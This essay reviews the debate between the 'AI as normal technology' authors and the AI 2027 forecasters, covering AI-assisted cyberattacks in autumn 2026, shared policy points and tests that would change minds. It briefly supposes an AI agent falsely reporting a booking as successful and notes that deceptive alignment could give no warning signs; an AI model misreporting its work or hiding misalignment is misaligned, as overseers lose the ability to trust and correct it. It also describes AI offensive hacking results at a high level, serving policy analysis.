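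That seems too pessimistic. The delay could be worth having even if it satisfies neither camp, because everyone who installs a repair benefits, including firms that never saw the model. It would fail if attackers could use another country's model during the six months, and the Five Eyes intelligence agencies seem to think they already can. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reads the agencies' June warning as an admission that nobody can now keep AI's hacking abilities away from malicious actors.

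GLM-5.3 also casts doubt on Alexander's 2025 prediction that company models would become dangerous long before open ones. According to *Media Monitor*, open models now trail company models by only a few months. Unless automated research lengthens that lead, restricting companies alone would gain very little time.

The release gave both sides a rare test of their forecasts. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) recalls that in April a prominent podcaster said Anthropic's Mythos model would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals. In early autumn, Lambert argued that GLM-5.3, which anyone could download, had reached the same level and that little had visibly changed. "Black October" followed, a rush of newly disclosed critical flaws in widely used software. At the end of that month, Lambert largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous about it.

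One experiment he describes shows why a dangerous ability doesn't lead directly to harm. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could take files from the computers of people who visited it in the Firefox browser. That is alarming, but a criminal would still have to lure people to the site before Firefox's makers fixed the flaw.

### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

By late November the test had begun to produce results. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers used software that security teams had designed to test their own defenses. It directs AI agents to search a network exhaustively for a way in and to learn from each failure. The best-known program, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in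 October, and the FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

The NCSC's findings mostly support Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to strengthen defenses at the receiving end. None of the weaknesses that attackers exploited was new. AI found them faster, so a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years could turn up in minutes. The agency judged that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. The AI programs are also noisy and therefore easy to detect, at least until someone builds a stealthier one.

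The findings are less clear about restriction. Open models made the attacks cheaper, which supports the warnings about GLM-5.3. But attackers also bought access to models from illegal resellers, so a ban on open models would have cut off only part of their supply.

Organizations could have stopped these attacks, but many hadn't taken the steps to do so. Richard Horne, who runs the NCSC, blames vulnerabilities that organizations have "tolerated for far too long", as Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. The NCSC's own announcement, *Cyber chief*, blames "tech on the cheap" and calls for urgent investment in resilience. Many mid-sized companies lack the resources to keep up, according to Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026), which also cites a Verizon report that at least one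 in five incidents hit a company with fewer than 1,000 employees. Resilience may be the right policy, but building it after decades of neglect will take longer than a month.

Events in the autumn also tested the essay's claim that automated tools for finding software flaws tend to favor defenders. The claim looks right for large software makers. Horne said that major suppliers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the volunteers and companies behind Linux had fixed more than a thousand in one month.

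So far, AI appears to help attackers more than the organizations that run the software. David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, explained why in September, according to Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. An attacker's AI gets a clear signal of success when a break-in works. A defender's AI gets no such signal, and it has to act on live systems, where a bad repair can cause the shutdown it was meant to prevent. So a person has to weigh each step and answer for it. Narayanan's own distinction between verifiable tasks and other tasks therefore favors the attacker here.

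The NCSC's reassurance about good practice may not last. On 1 December, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) described a test on the hardest simulated network the British government institute has built. Unlike the small company network in an earlier test, it had strong security controls, and the institute had not deliberately planted a way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The newer GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on every completed run without human help. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs.

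OpenAI's safeguards were off during these tests, so an ordinary customer couldn't easily do the same. But open models are only months behind, and their users can remove any safeguards. If the gap stays that small, criminals could have this ability during 2027. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* already tells all organizations that their risk calculations have changed. The result strengthens the case for both resilience and restriction, since even an imperfect restriction could give defenders a few more months to prepare.

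All of this evidence concerns people who use AI as a weapon, the danger Narayanan and Kapoor designed their policies for. It is much less informative about an AI with aims of its own.

### Whether "normal" discourages refusal

Audrey Watters, a critic of education technology, criticizes the normal technology view on different grounds. In her talk *Refusing "Normal Technology"* on 23 November 2026, Watters (2026) points out that Narayanan and Kapoor's previous book was called *AI Snake Oil*. She asks what changed between "snake oil" and "normal", and suspects that people have simply grown used to the false claims.

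Watters accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor chose the word "normal" to counter predictions of doom, which in her view exaggerate what AI can do and ignore society's ability to respond. But she thinks that placing AI in a line of earlier inventions also implies inevitability, because it assumes that technology always moves toward progress. She draws on the historian David Noble, who traced factory automation in postwar America to the interests of companies and the military. If powerful people chose that direction, other people can choose a different one or refuse the technology altogether. Shah, He and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Educational Technology*, find that refusal gets little respect in education, where even critics are optimistic by default.

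Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly reject the idea that technology determines its own course, so Watters is criticizing the associations of the word "normal" more than their argument. Others have used the word without drawing her conclusion. *AI is Manna for Writing Studies* treats AI as normal technology to connect it with questions that writing teachers have long debated, and says that this doesn't mean normalizing it.

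Still, Watters has found a real gap. Narayanan and Kapoor largely regard slow adoption as an obstacle to AI's benefits, and one that good policy can reduce. In their account, a school that considers AI and rejects it would count as a delay, and none of their four groups of measures is meant to help a school or a group of workers refuse AI. This is odd, because they want the people who use AI to control it, and choosing not to use a tool is the most basic form of control over it.

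## What the two sides agree on and what evidence would move them

In July 2025, people from both camps spent two days at a workshop looking for predictions about the next few years on which they strongly disagreed, and were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher who took part, then drafted a joint article, which Narayanan, Kapoor, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen revised until it represented all their views. Asterisk published the article, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in November 2025. It lists eleven points of agreement.

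### What they agree on

Five of the points are predictions, mostly about the years before "strong AGI". The authors use this term for AI that can do virtually everything people can, at least as well as the best of them but faster and more cheaply. Until then, both sides expect AI to be a normal technology. They also expect that if AI automates one part of AI research, another part will limit the pace, so progress will accelerate but not dramatically. In return, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if someone develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade, their view will have failed or stopped being useful.

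Both sides think AI might beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 and still be unable to book a flight to Paris reliably at the end of 2029. A human travel agent might choose an inconvenient departure time, but an AI might get lost on the airline's website, book nothing and report that it had succeeded. The *AI 2027* team thinks developers will probably fix such flaws within ten years, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to take much longer.

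They also agreed that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, though the *AI 2027* side barely agreed. The median dates on that side were 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2033 for Larsen and 2035 for Lifland. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least another 50 years.

Both sides expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) recounts that, a year after the article appeared, a mathematician at Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis while working with Claude. The prediction may still hold on a strict reading, because a person took part in the proof and mathematics doesn't need laboratory experiments. But the proof shows that opponents can both underestimate AI even when they agree.

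The other six points concern policy. Both sides consider alignment unsolved and expect AI systems to remain misaligned, often in ways that tests don't detect. They would therefore treat every system as possibly misaligned and never give it enough power to cause a catastrophe. They want AI companies to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to test models during and after training, and the law to protect whistleblowers and outside researchers. They also want governments to hire people who understand AI. Both sides think the spread of AI through the economy is generally good.

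Some of this agreement is weaker than it looks because the two sides have different reasons for it. Both say that today's AI must not control nuclear weapons, data centers, technology companies or government decisions. The *AI 2027* side sees this as a precaution that people might lift once they can show that an AI is trustworthy. Narayanan objects to such control in itself. In the keynote he published in AI as Normal Technology, he called a future in which AI owns and runs companies "already dystopian", whether or not the AI is aligned, because of what it would do to human dignity and democracy.

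The eleventh point matters most for the argument about priorities. Both sides say that a rapid, secret improvement in AI capabilities would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic, and that governments should watch for it. This is hard to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's advice, in their guide, to worry less about how fast capabilities develop. They could reply that the danger comes from the secrecy, which prevents oversight, rather than the speed. Even so, they have agreed that an advance in capabilities inside a laboratory can be an emergency before anyone deploys it.

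### Four questions that still divide them

The remaining disagreement comes down to four questions. Narayanan has publicly named some of the observations in this table that would count against his view. The others follow from what each side has argued.

| Question | Narayanan and Kapoor | What would count against them | The *AI 2027* authors | What would count against them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
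| How strong are the returns to automated research? | AI speeds up work that is easy to check, but creativity and real-world data limit the loop | Progress keeps accelerating on open-ended tasks too, without faster growth in computing power | Strong enough for progress to accelerate dramatically once AI does all the research | AI does nearly all the research at a company, and progress settles at a faster but steady pace |
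| Do skills learned in the laboratory transfer to the world? | Only partly; AI has to learn much of a job by doing it | An AI trained on games, code and simulations does an unfamiliar real job reliably | Well enough for general ability to come mostly from training inside AI companies | Models master every benchmark but still need large amounts of data from each new job |
| Can better AI overcome external bottlenecks? | Mostly not, because better technical design doesn't remove them | A jump in AI ability quickly shortens drug development or reorganizes firms, with no earlier reforms | Yes, increasingly, as AI approaches superintelligence | AI far better than today's leaves those timescales unchanged for years |
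| Would warning come in time? | Yes, if people measure the right things | A dangerous ability first appears at full strength despite careful testing | Perhaps not, because change may be fast, hidden or confined to a few companies | Dangerous behavior keeps appearing early, in small and visible forms, and people fix it |

If skills transfer well, AI companies can build very general systems without waiting for the outside world, which makes it more likely that progress will be fast and that warning signs will come late. Transfer is the easiest of the four questions to test now, because testing it doesn't require automating AI research first.

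### What Narayanan said would change his mind

In an April 2025 exchange, Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, pressed Narayanan on transfer and warning. Their *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* gives two causes for the "speed limit": AI has to learn from its failures under real conditions, and people don't like being test subjects.

Cotra suggested that an AI could get around this limit by transferring what it learns from other tasks. An AI that had practiced ten million times on video games might need only 10,000 examples of real work to become a lawyer, instead of ten million. If a law firm could supply 100 examples a day, ten million would take about 274 years, but 10,000 would take little more than three months.

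Narayanan agreed that such transfer would count heavily against the speed limit. He would also find it "super convincing" if a small team built an agent that could reliably shop or plan a wedding, even if it were too slow and expensive to sell, because he expects costs to fall. Another test he proposed was whether an AI could learn, mostly in a laboratory, to interview a client and draft an effective legal complaint. He said a general personal assistant that worked well by 2025 or 2026 would be "a big shift". The reliability study by his Princeton team later found only modest gains through mid-2026, so progress toward passing these tests was slower than the benchmark scores suggested.

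Cotra suspects instead that agents are unreliable because AI lacks one or two abilities, such as noticing its own mistakes and learning from a few examples. If AI reached human level at those, agents could become reliable at many kinds of work at about the same time. Narayanan accepts that this is possible but thinks slow improvement is more likely. A steady rise in reliability over the past two years doesn't show which of them is right, because Cotra's explanation also implies slow gains until AI acquires the missing abilities.

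Cotra believes that at some level of capability humanity should stop making AI more capable, at least until it has put protections in place, which might take years. Narayanan said he would be convinced that such a level exists if more capable AI shifted the balance in cybersecurity toward attackers. He saw no evidence of this in 2025. By September 2026, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was arguing that AI would help attackers much more than defenders. This is the kind of evidence Narayanan asked for, but it doesn't fully meet his condition, since large software makers are also using AI to fix flaws much faster.

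He wanted to measure the balance directly and regularly, through contests like the Cyber Grand Challenge, which the American defense research agency DARPA ran until 2016. Automated systems had to attack one another and defend themselves within seconds. As far as he knew, nobody had repeated it.

Cotra asked Narayanan what he would do if a controlled trial showed that AI could talk ordinary high school students through making the smallpox virus. He would first tighten the screening of materials and customers, because he considers a pause in AI development one of the least effective responses. But he could accept some version of a pause if the evidence was compelling and open models were well behind the best company models. If open models were not well behind, a pause wouldn't keep the ability from attackers.

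With open models now only months behind, that second condition may no longer hold. Evidence strong enough to justify a pause could then come too late for a pause to help. Cotra had worried about this and asked whether governments should secure in advance the option to restrict open models. She was torn, because researchers also use open models to study safety. Narayanan saw some value in the option but thought governments would lose their legitimacy if they restricted models now because of speculative future risks.

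### Building an early-warning system

Both expect a warning only if somebody is measuring. Narayanan said that if no warning came, the most likely reason would be too little of the right kind of measurement. In September 2025, he and Kapoor announced in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that they would expand their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which began as a common system for running AI agents through many benchmarks. They now want it to detect when agents become capable enough to transform fields such as law or medicine.

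Crossing such a threshold wouldn't refute their view, because they consider capability necessary for a large effect but not always sufficient. It would allow a better test of that view, since people could watch whether the barriers outside the laboratory still limit AI's effect in a field where it can clearly do most of the work.

Their newer project, CRUX, gives agents long, messy tasks without simple answers, including AI research. In its first results on research, expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" the papers that leading agents produced, according to Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They plan to repeat the test regularly with better models. An early-warning system needs this repetition because a single failure soon goes out of date.

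*Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) reports how 13 models performed on 45 tasks from across AI development, contributed by about 60 researchers. Each task starts from a working solution, and the agent is scored on how far it moves from that solution toward a perfect one on a hidden test. If the starting solution solves 11 percent of problems and the agent's solves 74 percent, the agent has gained 63 of the remaining 89 points and scores 71 percent. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, averaged 29.7 percent. No model averaged more than 6.2 percent on pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a language model.

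Yi and Gosai conclude, probably correctly, that recursive self-improvement hasn't arrived. But a score of 30 percent doesn't mean AI is 30 percent of the way there, because a perfect score can require zero prediction error, which no human researcher could achieve on ordinary text either. The trend in these scores will be more informative than their level.

Outsiders can usually run these tests only on the models that companies give them, while an intelligence explosion would begin with models that companies keep to themselves. Cotra therefore asked Narayanan to imagine having access to the companies' internal experiments and to records of how staff used AI. He replied that if those records showed AI rapidly taking on the authority of a team leader, making purchasing decisions and moving large sums of money, this would be "really strong evidence" and would substantially change his views.

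METR's assessment of Anthropic is the closest anyone has come to that view from inside, but it measured how much faster the company's models were improving, not how much authority its staff had handed over. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, adds reasons for caution: Anthropic commissioned the report, METR has close ties to the industry, and the report came out shortly before Anthropic's stock market debut. None of this shows that the estimate is wrong, but a company preparing to sell shares gains from looking as if it is accelerating, so a public warning system shouldn't depend on evidence the company can redact.

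Warning signs also help only if someone acts on them. OpenAI staff saw signs of trouble in May, but the break-in at Hugging Face still happened in July. Narayanan can fairly say that the problem appeared early and on a small scale. But Kokotajlo points out in an 80,000 Hours Podcast interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026) that deceptive alignment would produce no such signs.

### Is recursive self-improvement a crux?

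Recursive self-improvement is a crux for Alexander but not for Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect external bottlenecks to hold however fast AI improves its own design. In the joint article, they regard strong AGI as a property of a system and its environment together, so a company can't create it in a laboratory by enlarging a language model. The system would have to learn through feedback from the world, which would limit its pace. Self-improvement would give the company a faster and more efficient model, but that model would still have to go through this slow learning. For Narayanan and Kapoor, the crux is whether abilities learned in one setting transfer to others.

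This defense works for Narayanan and Kapoor's economic forecast. Someone confident that bottlenecks will hold can learn that a laboratory has automated its research and still expect hospitals to change slowly. The defense works less well for safety, because Narayanan and Kapoor also admit they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens.

Suppose they thought their view had a 10 percent chance of being wrong without self-improvement and a 30 percent chance with it. (They give no such figures.) Self-improvement wouldn't reverse their conclusion, so it wouldn't strictly be a crux. But it would triple the chance that they had badly underestimated the danger, which should change how much money and attention they want to devote to it. They also say that, because their view is a coherent whole, they are more likely to be entirely wrong than slightly wrong. That makes the higher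 chance of error more serious.

### How the positions have moved

Narayanan and Kapoor have changed their emphasis more than their thesis. Besides adding his "unless and until" condition, Narayanan said in his July 2026 keynote that people should take recursive self-improvement seriously, though he wasn't very worried about it. By November, he, Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani had put measuring progress toward it first among the research directions listed for their new nonprofit, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. They say they take recursive self-improvement seriously because their model of AI progress differs from the one behind most forecasts of it. That is a sensible reason, because the most useful tests of a theory are those where rival theories predict different results.

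*The missing quadrant* refers to a chart with two axes: how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society, and how seriously they take the bottlenecks. Many AI executives are high on the first and low on the second. Surprisingly, some of the industry's fiercest critics are too, and they concentrate on slowing AI down because they think a superintelligence would overcome every obstacle. Defenders of existing institutions are low on potential and high on bottlenecks. Kapoor and colleagues want to take both seriously.

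When Kapoor and colleagues identify a bottleneck, they look for ways to ease it. They accept that clinical trials will delay new cures, for example, but ask whether computer simulations could replace some tests and how regulators could work faster. They also criticize people who protect the status quo for its own sake, such as those who resist driverless cars that are safer than human drivers.

They expect AI's effects to be slow because institutions are slow, but their reform program is meant to make institutions faster. If it succeeds, AI could transform medicine sooner than they predicted, and it would be hard to tell whether the reforms or the AI had removed the obstacle.

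Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) followed their prediction in *AI 2027* with a second scenario, *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, which they say describes what should happen. In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The full scenario (AI Futures Project, *AI 2040*) dates the agreement to 2029.

Under Plan A, the two governments would first locate existing AI chips, move them to licensed data centers and let each other's inspectors in. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander's explanation of the plan on Astral Codex Ten, reports an estimate that they could do this for 98.5 percent of the chips, and that a hidden project using the other 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. The governments would then raise a shared limit on AI capabilities, pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human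 experts, and use those AIs to work on alignment.

Parts of the plan would suit Narayanan and Kapoor. Companies would have to publish their AI research, "everything but the model weights", as Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look*. Dozens of companies around the world would catch up with the leaders, so no small group would control the technology. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox published, Kokotajlo said it would be much better if AI companies automated other jobs first and their own last, which is close to an argument for diffusion before self-improvement.

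In *total research transparency would be nice*, Cotra calls research transparency the "beating heart" of the plan. Narayanan told her in 2025 that he strongly supported letting outsiders see how AI companies use their own systems, because this restricts freedom much less than banning open models. He added that if safety advocates couldn't achieve this transparency, they had little reason to pursue a ban. *AI 2040* combines transparency with heavier restrictions, since it would also control nearly every advanced chip and set a legal limit on AI capabilities.

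The plan also assumes that external bottlenecks will be overcome. Even during its "slowdown", the economy roughly doubles every year, and by 2036–37 only 8 percent of Americans still have jobs. A reader who shares Narayanan and Kapoor's assumptions would find this slow scenario almost as implausible as the fast one. Alexander concedes that if AI brings only a few impressive inventions in the 2040s, he is wrong about everything, and says the plan then doesn't much matter. It would still matter to Narayanan and Kapoor, because even if a ceiling that AI never reaches does little harm, international chip controls and inspections would burden companies and give two governments great power over a useful technology.

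*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* raises the practical objection that the plan is incomplete. The plan explains in detail how each country could monitor the other's chips and threaten to destroy them, but it lacks procedures for making decisions together. This gap is serious because the two governments would have to agree repeatedly on when it was safe to raise the ceiling. The plan puts the chance of anything like it happening at 5 to 20 percent, and Kokotajlo sees about a 15 percent risk of total catastrophe even if it does happen.

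### The limits of responsible skepticism

The philosopher Dan Williams leans toward the skeptics but thinks they claim too much. He accepts that AI is improving rapidly and that machines could in principle do whatever human minds do, but he doubts that self-improvement, superintelligence and social transformation will all come within a few years. He calls this position responsible skepticism. One of his reasons is that a prediction of the largest and fastest change in human history is an extraordinary claim, and such claims usually turn out to be false.

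That rule has worked badly for AI capabilities. Williams notes that superforecasters in a 2022 tournament gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI achieved one in July 2025. The time horizon that METR measures on software tasks has doubled every three to four months since 2024, compared with about every seven months over the whole period since 2019. Williams also credits a 2021 scenario by Kokotajlo with predicting AI's development up to 2026 surprisingly well.

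Narayanan and Kapoor praise the same scenario in their guide, but only for its predictions about technology. They say that its predictions about social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction and that Kokotajlo conceded this. His record therefore supports taking his capability forecasts seriously, but gives much less reason to trust his account of how society will respond.

Williams knows of no decisive argument against an early superintelligence, so skeptics have to allow that it may happen, and he thinks that possibility should weigh heavily in collective decisions. He also argues that even the best skeptical arguments concern speed and scale. They suggest that AI will improve itself more slowly, become superhuman less evenly and change society more gradually than its most excited observers expect, but they don't show that its development will lead to a different outcome.

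The second limit creates a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's planning horizon. They agree in the joint article that AI could eventually automate most cognitive tasks, but they consider it futile to plan for the world that follows. If that world is 20 years away instead of three, governments will have more time to learn from early failures. But they will still have to decide which powers to reserve for people, and companies will make many of those decisions before then, each time they let an AI do something that used to need a person's approval.
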